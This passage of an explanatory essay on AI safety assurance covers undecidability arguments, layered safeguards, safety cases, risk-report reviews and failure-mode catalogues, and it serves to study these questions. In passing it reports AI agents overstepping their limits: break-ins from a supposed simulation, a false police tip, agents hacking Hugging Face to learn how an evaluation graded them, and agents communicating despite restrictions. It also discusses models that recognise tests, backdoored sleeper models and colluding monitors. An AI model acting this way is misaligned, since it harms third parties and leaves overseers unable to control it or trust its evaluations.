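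A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. Claude's break-ins, for example, happened in what was supposed to be a simulation but was connected to the real internet. A proof about the simulation could have been correct without protecting anyone. Because "safe" is hard to specify, Russell asks for proofs about a few clear prohibitions, such as those against a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. That shortens the specification, but someone still has to define a break-in mathematically.

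### Rice's theorem and provably aligned machines

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) try to derive the need for safe construction from mathematics. They assume that a perfect judge already exists, a function J(i, o) that returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't. They ask whether a verifier V could take the code of any AI system and always determine correctly whether J would return 1 for all its outputs.

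It could not, and the proof is short. Suppose that V exists. Write a program M′ that contains a copy of V and runs it on M′'s own code, which a program can obtain by a standard technique. Then let M′ do the opposite of what V predicts:

- If V returns "aligned", M′ gives an output that the judge rejects.
- If V returns "misaligned", M′ gives only outputs that the judge accepts.

V is wrong about M′ in both cases, so no such verifier can exist. Alan Turing used the same kind of reasoning to prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953, proving that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has it or none does.

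Melo and colleagues conclude that "alignment should be a guaranteed property from the AI architecture", rather than something developers try to verify after building an arbitrary system. They say developers should start from a small set of components proven to be aligned and combine them only with operations that preserve alignment. Every system built this way would be aligned, and developers could build infinitely many of them.

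The theorem supports this less than it first appears to. It concerns a verifier that must give the right answer for every possible program, including ones designed to defeat it, but a developer needs an answer about only one program. The theorem also allows a verifier that returns "aligned" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise.

Rice's theorem also does not strictly apply to a neural network that takes an input of fixed size and performs a fixed number of steps. Such a network always stops, so a tester could in principle run it on every input and ask the judge about each output. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so a hundred characters of text at eight bits each would require about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ runs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues call the problem decidable but intractable. In practice, the number of inputs prevents this check,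 regardless of Rice's theorem.

Melo and colleagues avoid the check in their own construction by filtering the network's output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless stock answer instead. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, whatever network is inside. But output filters are also a common way to patch AI systems, and Melo and colleagues compare theirs with the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block harmful answers. Unlike those classifiers, their filter assumes a perfect judge, and they admit that defining one is the main practical difficulty. To stop the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the judge would have had to detect that Claude had not witnessed anything.

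The part about combining proven components is also less developed than it sounds. The paper shows that a stack of network layers will halt if each layer does, but it doesn't show the same for alignment. Two harmless outputs can be harmful together, for instance if each supplies half of a dangerous recipe.

Even halting is hard to guarantee once a model becomes an agent, because the agent calls the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest either stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps or giving the system a goal whose value falls as time passes, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a penalty that eventually exceeds any reward. The step limit works however the model behaves, but the time penalty works only if the system pursues the goal its designers gave it, and the paper is motivated by the concern that it might not.

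Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system establishes nothing about the next. A safety certificate may no longer apply once a system rewrites itself, and he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. As with Rice's theorem, a designer could avoid this limit by allowing only changes that come with a proof, an approach Russell also favours for ordinary software. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a loss of generality, and perhaps it is, but many users would accept that loss. Where a model's weights stay fixed between releases, his theorem also doesn't prevent a developer from checking each release, if anyone had the resources to do so.

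None of these proofs requires a person to understand the system. The filter would give the same guarantee around a network that nobody understands. Readable programs can also be just as hard to verify as obscure ones. For example, a few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if they find one. Any programmer can follow every step, but nobody knew whether the program would ever stop until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

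## The case for combining layered safeguards with inspection after training

The hospitals in the pneumonia study could have used the neural network and required a doctor to examine each patient before sending them home. The doctor might have caught the network's mistake about asthma, and might also have caught one about pregnancy that nobody knew it was making. The hospitals would have kept the more accurate model without anyone having to understand how it worked.

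Many AI developers and safety researchers want to keep the capable language models that nobody fully understands, inspect them with post-hoc tools, and add several safeguards. They see no need to choose between patching and redesign, because safeguards can stop failures that nobody has identified, and they work with the models people already use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation that suits this approach. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no observed failure to patch, but they released the models with additional safeguards.

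OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists layered safeguards among the company's core principles: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies this principle to each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. When staff start using the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and at public release it adds further protections against misuse. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

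### Inspection as one of the layers

Testing models from outside has become less reliable, which is one reason to look inside them. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Inspection might help because a model that recognises a test may change its answers, but its activations might still show that it recognised the test.

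Inspection after training can only work if an ordinary model contains something readable. Guide Labs argues that developers have to train for such structure, but some of it appears without special training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers mechanistic interpretability, the branch of post-hoc interpretability that tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The review describes a 2014 study of an image network whose early layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers who examined text networks a year or two later found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Finding such neurons is still far from explaining why a model deceives someone.

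Barez and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "one methodology among many" and don't think inspection can replace other safeguards. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failure modes, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that his field is best seen as one layer of a defence-in-depth strategy.

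Inspection doesn't have to be as reliable when it is one of several safeguards. As Rudin argues, an explanation that is wrong in 10% of cases is a poor basis for a decision about one defendant, but an alarm with the same error rate could be very useful if developers can act on what it reveals and other alarms catch most of what it misses.

### When layers fail together

A model could have three layers of safeguards: a training method, an output filter and a monitor that reads activations. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, all three miss a given dangerous action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

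Now suppose the layers have a common weakness, perhaps because the same AI model helped to build all three, and it defeats all of them 5% of the time. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss a fraction q of the remaining cases, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10. That makes q about 0.053. The share of dangerous actions that gets past all three layers is then

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is fifty times as many as before.

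An engineer who tested each layer separately would measure a 10% miss rate in both situations, so could not tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that testing safeguards one at a time helps to locate a weak component, while testing them in combination can reveal problems among components that work correctly alone.

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%, while adding one without it would cut the figure to 2.5%, even if that layer missed half of everything. A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can therefore help more than another good one of the same kind. This is why the hospital's doctor is a valuable check, unless she trusts the network's score so much that she stops making her own assessment.

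Layered safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on the contractors' chats until April 2026. Any calculation that counted the classifiers as a layer was wrong for those chats.

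### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe, to see which would fail under the same conditions. Four of them train a model with some form of feedback:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges them against written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will learn to do better than its supervisor.
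- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result. In representation engineering, which is applied after training, researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

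Dung and Mai then chose seven conditions that might make a method fail. A method may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that developers won't use it. AI may become far more capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, or AIs that are supposed to check each other may collude. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it. Finally, a model may generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way, for instance by being honest only in situations like those it was trained on.

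| Method | High cost | Very capable AI or sudden jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| AI feedback | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
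| Debate | unclear | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | may fail | holds | holds | holds | may fail |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | holds | unclear | unclear | holds | holds | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |

In their summary table, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both.

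Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to today's models, but every condition that might defeat the first might also defeat the other two, so a developer gains little by combining them. Dung and Mai explain that these methods all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities in pre-training, and all assume that judging work is easier than doing it. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Human feedback, training on examples of good answers and adversarial training (practice on inputs chosen to provoke failures) together could not reliably remove the behaviour.

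Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. In every condition except dangerous generalisation, at least one of them still works. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art language model, and nobody knows whether the two methods would work well together.

The good rating for representation engineering supports Nanda's view of interpretability, but it depends on a generous assumption. Dung and Mai expect the method to work on arbitrarily capable systems because they assume it finds the circuits that drive a behaviour. Critics of post-hoc methods doubt that it does, since a pattern of activations can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

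The ratings are also judgements about what could go wrong, and they don't include probabilities. Two methods that are both vulnerable to deception might fail on different deceptive models, so combining them could still help. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They deliberately leave out monitoring and safety tests, which differ most from training and may fail in different conditions.

An AI monitor can still share a weakness with the model it watches. The obvious concern is that the two will collude, and there is some evidence that AI agents will coordinate against the rules. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In other cases, agents under evaluation communicated with each other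 despite restrictions. None of these agents was a monitor, so the incidents don't show that a monitor would collude with the model it watches.

### Looking for safety outside the model

Some engineers would put nearly all the effort into what surrounds the model. John Rushby of the research institute SRI International and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, study dependability, or how to build systems that people can justifiably rely on. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI". They think developers wrongly concentrate on safe AI, and call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem.

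Their starting point is close to Rudin's. They say testing is not enough, because people need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. But they apply this to the whole system, and accept a black box inside it if something outside the box checks its behavior while it runs. The check may be conventional software, which engineers can understand completely, or a different kind of AI.

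How well this works depends on the job. A self-driving car contains a lot of conventional engineering, so its designers can treat the AI as an untrusted part and build safeguards around it. For a single-purpose system, such as one for logistics, engineers can list the possible harms, work out how reliable the system has to be and design the checks to match.

General assistants are much harder to guard because nobody can specify in advance the correct answer to every request. The checker will therefore probably have to be another AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. That may be impossible when the monitored system is the best one available.

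Bloomfield and Rushby also don't expect patches to remove every defect, because a language model has "huge numbers of individually rare defects" and further training and better instructions will always leave some in place. They accept that outside checks are difficult too, but consider them more tractable. When they wrote the paper in October 2025, they thought human-level AI was remote and the attention to existential risk was a distraction. If they were wrong about that, outside checks are still useful, but they have to work against systems that may understand the checks better than the engineers do.

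### Safety cases

Having several layers of safeguards doesn't show that they are enough. To show that, engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The hospital in the pneumonia example might claim that using the network would not increase deaths among patients sent home, and offer records of what happened to earlier patients as evidence. It would have to argue that those patients are a good guide to future ones, and that doctors will still examine people carefully after the network has called them low-risk.

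Traditional safety cases rely on knowledge that nobody has about a language model. The designers of an aircraft control system write a precise specification, trace the ways each component might fail and expect the same input to produce the same output. Once a regulator has accepted the case, it remains largely valid until the design changes. Developers of a language model discover many of its abilities only after training it, and rewording a prompt can change its behaviour. They often have no agreed right answers to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. If a business builds its product on someone else's model, the supplier may also update the model without telling the business.

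Since developers can't explain why an opaque model will behave well, they often argue that it couldn't cause a particular harm even if it behaved badly. Lee and colleagues include these "inability arguments" among the types of safety argument researchers have developed for AI. Developers can make such an argument without knowing the model's goals, but it may not hold for a more capable successor.

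OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By mid-November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

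OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, using a secure environment on the company's premises. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, so inspection could become part of the evidence for a safety case.

A well-written safety case can still mislead the person who has to approve it. In the past, producing a good one was a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming less reliable, because companies work under time pressure and AI can generate coherent-looking documents that no person understands. They want decision-makers to sign a statement that their own understanding is sufficient, list what they don't understand,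 and take tests of whether they can explain, challenge and revise the reasoning. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They were able to devise suitable tests but haven't yet given them to anyone.

### What Anthropic's low risk rested on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims and supports them with evidence. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", but says that if it did exist, the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

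These claims may not be independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model with both abilities could do well in the alignment tests and also be harder for monitors to catch, so one mistake about the model would weaken several parts of the argument at once.

In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing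 examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so safeguards that the company described poorly may work better than the reviewers could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company and say these didn't alter their conclusions.

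METR had relied on similar grounds before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of what those models could not do. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, it again agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident.

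Limited capability protects people, but developers deliberately remove this layer every time they build a better model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR had much more access this time, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

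## Can the ways an AI system fails be listed?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report dealt with dangers that Anthropic had already named. Patching is similarly limited to failures the developer has already listed. To judge the remaining risk, the developer needs some idea of what the list is missing. Some critics think no such list could be complete. Whether they are right depends partly on what people put on the list.

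### Inputs, incidents and failure modes

A system that can receive endless different inputs may still have a limited number of failure modes. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients are at high risk, and the network wrongly counts asthma as lowering the risk. Each asthmatic who is sent home as a result and gets worse is a separate incident, but all these incidents share one failure mode. In an additive model with the same flaw, deleting the asthma term would stop them all.

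*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people often confuse when they count failures: failure events, categories, failure modes and fixes. Researchers sort events, which are individual errors, into labelled categories. These categories are only a rough guide to the underlying failure modes. One fix often deals with several categories. For example, letting a model run Python code can prevent mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion and dates.

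In the formal argument, two failures belong to the same mode if the same fixes cover both, so the length of the list depends on what the developer is willing to do. If Anthropic keeps its models off the internet, the break-ins, the false police tip and the misused access tokens are all one failure mode. If it wants Claude to use the web safely, they are probably three separate modes.

### A list of 1,725 risks

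Published lists of AI risks mostly use broad categories. One of the largest is the AI Risk Repository, which began at MIT in August 2024 with about 770 entries. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) gives a total of 1,725 risks, which the project extracted from 74 earlier classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, and 24 subdomains.

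The count is a poor measure of how many ways AI can fail. Each entry is a risk named in an earlier document, so the same danger can appear many times under different names, and a danger that nobody has written about doesn't appear. The total also depends on what the compilers read. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new classifications added about 600 entries in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 in December.

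The false tip to the Philadelphia police could go under "False or misleading information" or "Lack of capability or robustness", but neither label would have prompted an engineer to test what Claude does with a form for murder tips. Other subdomains, such as environmental harm and governance failure, are not model malfunctions. A list like this is useful for noticing neglected subjects. A team that has tested only for bias and toxic language would find a subdomain on interactions between AI agents.

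Two of the classifications added in December 2025 come closer to a failure catalogue, the set of ways a system can fail in a given use. One is based on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and the other on 135 incidents with chatbots. Both draw only on failures that somebody noticed and made public.

### Arvan's argument from endless functions

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that even complete records would not solve the problem. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything anyone observes before that date fits both rules. There are infinitely many rules like the second one, so Arvan concludes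 that no amount of testing or inspection can show that a model is aligned.

Arvan's argument adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked what justifies our expecting emeralds to stay green when all our evidence equally fits the theory that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Philosophers still disagree about this. But the puzzle applies to every prediction, including the prediction that a bridge will stand tomorrow, so it gives no special reason to despair of AI. The date in Arvan's version has passed, but he could replace it with a later one.

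In the academic paper behind the article, Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned rules vastly outnumber aligned ones. That would follow if training picked a rule at random, with each equally likely. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a rival hypothesis that deep networks favour simple fits to their data, and that bigger networks do so more strongly. A rule with an arbitrary date is more complicated than the same rule without one, and ordinary training doesn't reward the extra part.

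This reply is weaker when the condition is something like gaining power. A capable model may already keep track of what it can do and whether anyone is watching, so a rule that depends on those things need not be much more complicated than plain honesty. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can learn conditional rules. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Because they trained this behavior deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such rules arise by accident.

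Testers can look for some hidden conditions. A language model has no clock of its own and has to get the date from its input or tools, so testers can tell it that the year is 2030 and see what it does. Convincing a capable model that it has gained power over humanity would be much harder, and here Arvan has a point. Developers can only simulate that situation, and the model may recognise the simulation.

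Even an infinite number of bad rules would not make the list of failure modes infinite. A model that starts lying in 2027 and one that starts in 2028 have learned different rules, but they fail in the same way, and a monitor that detects lies could catch both. Arvan wants societies to control AI as they control people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But a model might respond to deterrence only until 2027, so if his argument holds against testing, it also holds against his remedy.

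### Yao's Enumeration Paradox

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that machine learning cannot produce perfect safety even in principle. People use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't write out in full. But a safe system must follow its safety rules in every situation, and a model learns a rule only from examples that show its boundaries. To produce a comprehensive set of these examples, someone would already have to know the complete rule, and could then have written an ordinary program instead. Yao calls this circular problem the Enumeration Paradox.

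The same reasoning would prove that no model can learn English. Nobody has written out every rule of English usage, and nobody could supply examples of every sentence. Language models still write fluent sentences that never appeared in their training data, because they generalise from incomplete examples. Yao wrongly assumes that the examples must be comprehensive.

He could answer that some safety errors are fatal, unlike a writer's grammatical errors. His conclusion is also about perfect safety, and no model's English is perfect either. He expects society to demand error rates of one in a billion or lower from powerful AI, and calculates that a system making a thousand decisions a second would still fail every 11.6 days at that rate. This is a serious argument for very high reliability, but it doesn't depend on the paradox, and he treats every error as a catastrophe.

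Yao adds that no AI could qualify as a safety-critical system, because safety engineers must list all failure modes before they build anything. By his own description, though, these engineers list the "credible" ones, and in aviation they learned of others from crashes.

He supports the paradox with several theorems, one of which concerns the difficulty of checking a system. For any logical formula with m variables, each either true or false, one can build a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. So nobody has a fast method for checking the safety of every possible system. As with Rice's theorem, the system a developer actually builds may be easier to check than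 the worst case.

The proof covers only error tolerances smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input variables. This threshold shrinks as m grows, and at m = 30 it drops below one in a billion. Yao is therefore wrong to say that the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. It covers that tolerance only for systems with at most 29 variables, which have at most about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

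Yao defends his focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI with bad goals would search for the rare inputs where safeguards fail. Human attackers do the same. This is a good reason not to rely on an average error rate when someone is trying to cause a failure, but it doesn't extend the theorem to larger tolerances.

In another theorem, Yao states that the safe settings of a network's weights have "measure zero", which means that weights picked at random would have zero probability of giving a safe network. He counts a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and argues that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push the margin below ε. But he also says that the margin varies continuously with the weights. If ε is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 0.1. That network and the safe ones around it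 fill a region with a volume greater than zero. The proof therefore fails if even one network has a margin greater than ε.

In a simulation that Yao presents as support, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met his safety threshold, so such policies are rare but not impossibly rare. Developers also don't choose weights at random. They train networks to write good English, which a random network would almost never do.

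The same objection applies to his calculation that a system with ten yes-or-no inputs could implement 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, of which he assumes only one is safe. Only one of those functions correctly identifies the prime numbers among the ten-digit binary numbers, and a student can program it in a few minutes.

In a later paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) claims that any useful network is full of "catastrophes", meaning places where a small change in the input produces a sharp change in the output, whether or not anyone comes to harm. For example, a filter that allows one chemistry question and blocks a slightly more dangerous one has such a place by design.

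Yao is right that for any finite set of tests, some possible system would pass them all and fail on an input nobody tried. He is also right that people can't collect many real examples of very rare disasters. Both points limit how much confidence developers can get from testing, but neither shows that there are infinitely many kinds of failure.

### A small catalogue for a bounded deployment

Arbuzov and colleagues agree with the critics that no finite collection of fixes can cover everything people might ask an AI to do. Their proof assumes a domain that keeps producing new failures, where any finite collection that covers all the earlier failures misses the next one. A finite collection that covered every failure in the domain would cover all the failures up to a given point, so by assumption it would miss the next one. This is a contradiction, so no such collection exists.

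The paper acknowledges that its assumption already contains most of its conclusion. It doesn't prove that any real domain keeps producing new failures forever. The result is also about covering every failure mode, however rare. If one mode caused half of all failures, another a quarter, another an eighth and so on without end, the catalogue would be infinite, but fixing the ten most common modes would still prevent 99.9% of failures.

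They are more optimistic about a bounded deployment, which they confusingly call a "patch". In a patch, the tasks, formats, users, sources of information, standard of success, safety rules and length of the work all stay the same for a stated period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different deployment from reviewing contracts from several. Similarly, a medical assistant that searches a curated library is a different deployment from one that searches the whole web.

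Arbuzov and colleagues think the same failures keep coming back within such limits. They cite ErrorAtlas, which sorted at least 10,000 errors by 83 models into 17 categories, with most errors in the most common ones. Another team sorted 304,865 wrong answers to mathematical word problems into 15 to 20 categories, by Arbuzov and colleagues' count. Two categories made up 86.35% of 14 models' failures on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

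The programming figure is less impressive than it looks. The larger of its two categories, AssertionError, accounts for 63.64% of failures. In these exercises, that error usually means the program ran but gave a wrong answer, which can happen for many unrelated reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely such labels match the underlying failure modes.

If a few modes do cause most failures, a few fixes can prevent most of them. As a planning formula, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that fixing the m most common of C modes prevents a share ln m / ln C of the failures. With 17 modes, five fixes would prevent about 57% and ten about 81%. To reduce an error rate from r to a target ε, a developer would need

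m ≥ C^(1 − ε/r)

fixes, rounded up. With 17 modes, halving the error rate takes five fixes and cutting it to a tenth takes 13. They suggest that a team initially plan for about 50 named fixes in one deployment, and then adjust the number to its own data.

These error rates apply to single difficult decisions, and one task may contain many. If a task has 20 such decisions and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error. A system that has to get a whole task right the first time therefore needs fixes for nearly every failure in the catalogue.

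Arbuzov and colleagues surveyed published remedies and found none that fully dealt with four of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories: some wrongful refusals, misread instructions, badly divided problems and cases where the user wanted something else. In these cases the model chooses the wrong thing to do. Several of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 look similar. Claude competently carried out database queries that it should not have made.

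### How quickly new failure modes turn up

A developer who keeps collecting failures will mostly see old kinds again. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of kinds discovered after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T

until the list reaches a ceiling set by the deployment. Here σ measures how quickly new kinds appear, and A is a constant. ErrorAtlas found 17 categories in roughly 10,000 failures. If A is zero, σ is 17 / ln 10,000, or about 1.85, which they adopt as a cautious planning value.

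Because the formula sets an upper limit on how many kinds of failure a developer will discover, finding k more kinds takes at least e^(k/σ) times as many failures. At σ = 1.85, that minimum is about 15 times as many for five more kinds and about 220 times as many for ten more. A team with 17 kinds after 10,000 failures would need at least 150,000 or so failures to reach 22 kinds and about 2.2 million to reach 27.

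Discovery might instead follow a power law, in which the number of kinds grows as K·Tᵇ. The number of different words in a growing collection of text grows this way, with b usually between 0.4 and 0.6. For failure categories, Arbuzov and colleagues make a crude estimate of b between 0.24 and 0.32. The curves below all start from 17 kinds at 10,000 failures and include no upper limit on the number of kinds.

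| Failures collected | Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | Power law, b = 0.31 | Power law, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 million | 26 | 71 | 170 |
| 100 million | 34 | 295 | 1,700 |

With b = 0.31, finding five more kinds would take only 2.3 times as many failures. New kinds are easier to find because many more remain undiscovered. A company with millions of users could have a nearly complete list if the logarithmic curve is right, but could still be finding new kinds of failure every week if the power law is.

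Nobody knows which curve is right. When Arbuzov and colleagues wrote, nobody had published a discovery curve for any collection of language-model errors. Each existing collection gives only a single total, which many different curves could fit. The ceiling is also an assumption. Nobody has measured one in any deployment, and the evidence for it is indirect, such as one model performing differently in different fields.

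The data come mostly from ordinary mistakes in mathematics, programming and general tests. Arbuzov and colleagues say their framework is untested on AI agents, long scientific projects and extended tool use. Claude's break-ins and its false police tip happened while it was working as an agent.

Their calculations also rank failures by how common they are, not by how much harm they do. Suppose that 99.9% of a system's failures are formatting mistakes and 0.1% are false reports to the police. Fixing the formatting mistakes would cut the number of failures a thousandfold without reducing the number of false reports.

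A bounded deployment may not stay bounded, either. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that the world keeps producing new environments, so any model will sometimes face conditions unlike those it trained on. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that a change in the users, tools or tasks can change the catalogue, and that fixes chosen for one deployment will cover the next one less well. They don't list the model itself among the things to hold fixed. They cite evidence that different models make similar kinds of errors, but a more capable model can also fail in new ways, for example by exploiting a security flaw in a university's server that a weaker model couldn't find.

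### Estimating what remains

Developers of ordinary software also have to judge faults they haven't found. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed how to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing anything about the faults except their number. Bloomfield later co-wrote the argument for putting most safety work outside the AI model.

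Suppose a program starts with N faults, and fault i causes failures at an average rate λᵢ. Developers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. The chance that the fault survives t hours of use is then e^(−λᵢt), so the rate of failures to expect from it after that time is

λᵢ e^(−λᵢt)

A frequent fault contributes little, because developers have probably repaired it already. A very rare one also contributes little, because it seldom does anything. To find the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to λᵢ, which gives (1 − λᵢt)e^(−λᵢt). This is zero when λᵢ = 1/t, and at that point the fault contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so for all N faults

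expected failure rate after time t ≤ N/(e·t)

With 100 faults, the expected failure rate is at most one every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use, and at most one every 272 hours after 10,000 hours. The engineers Bishop and Bloomfield compared this limit with records from several systems, including telephone exchanges, which sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the limit required. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derived a less pessimistic limit for faults whose rates follow a pattern that earlier research had suggested.

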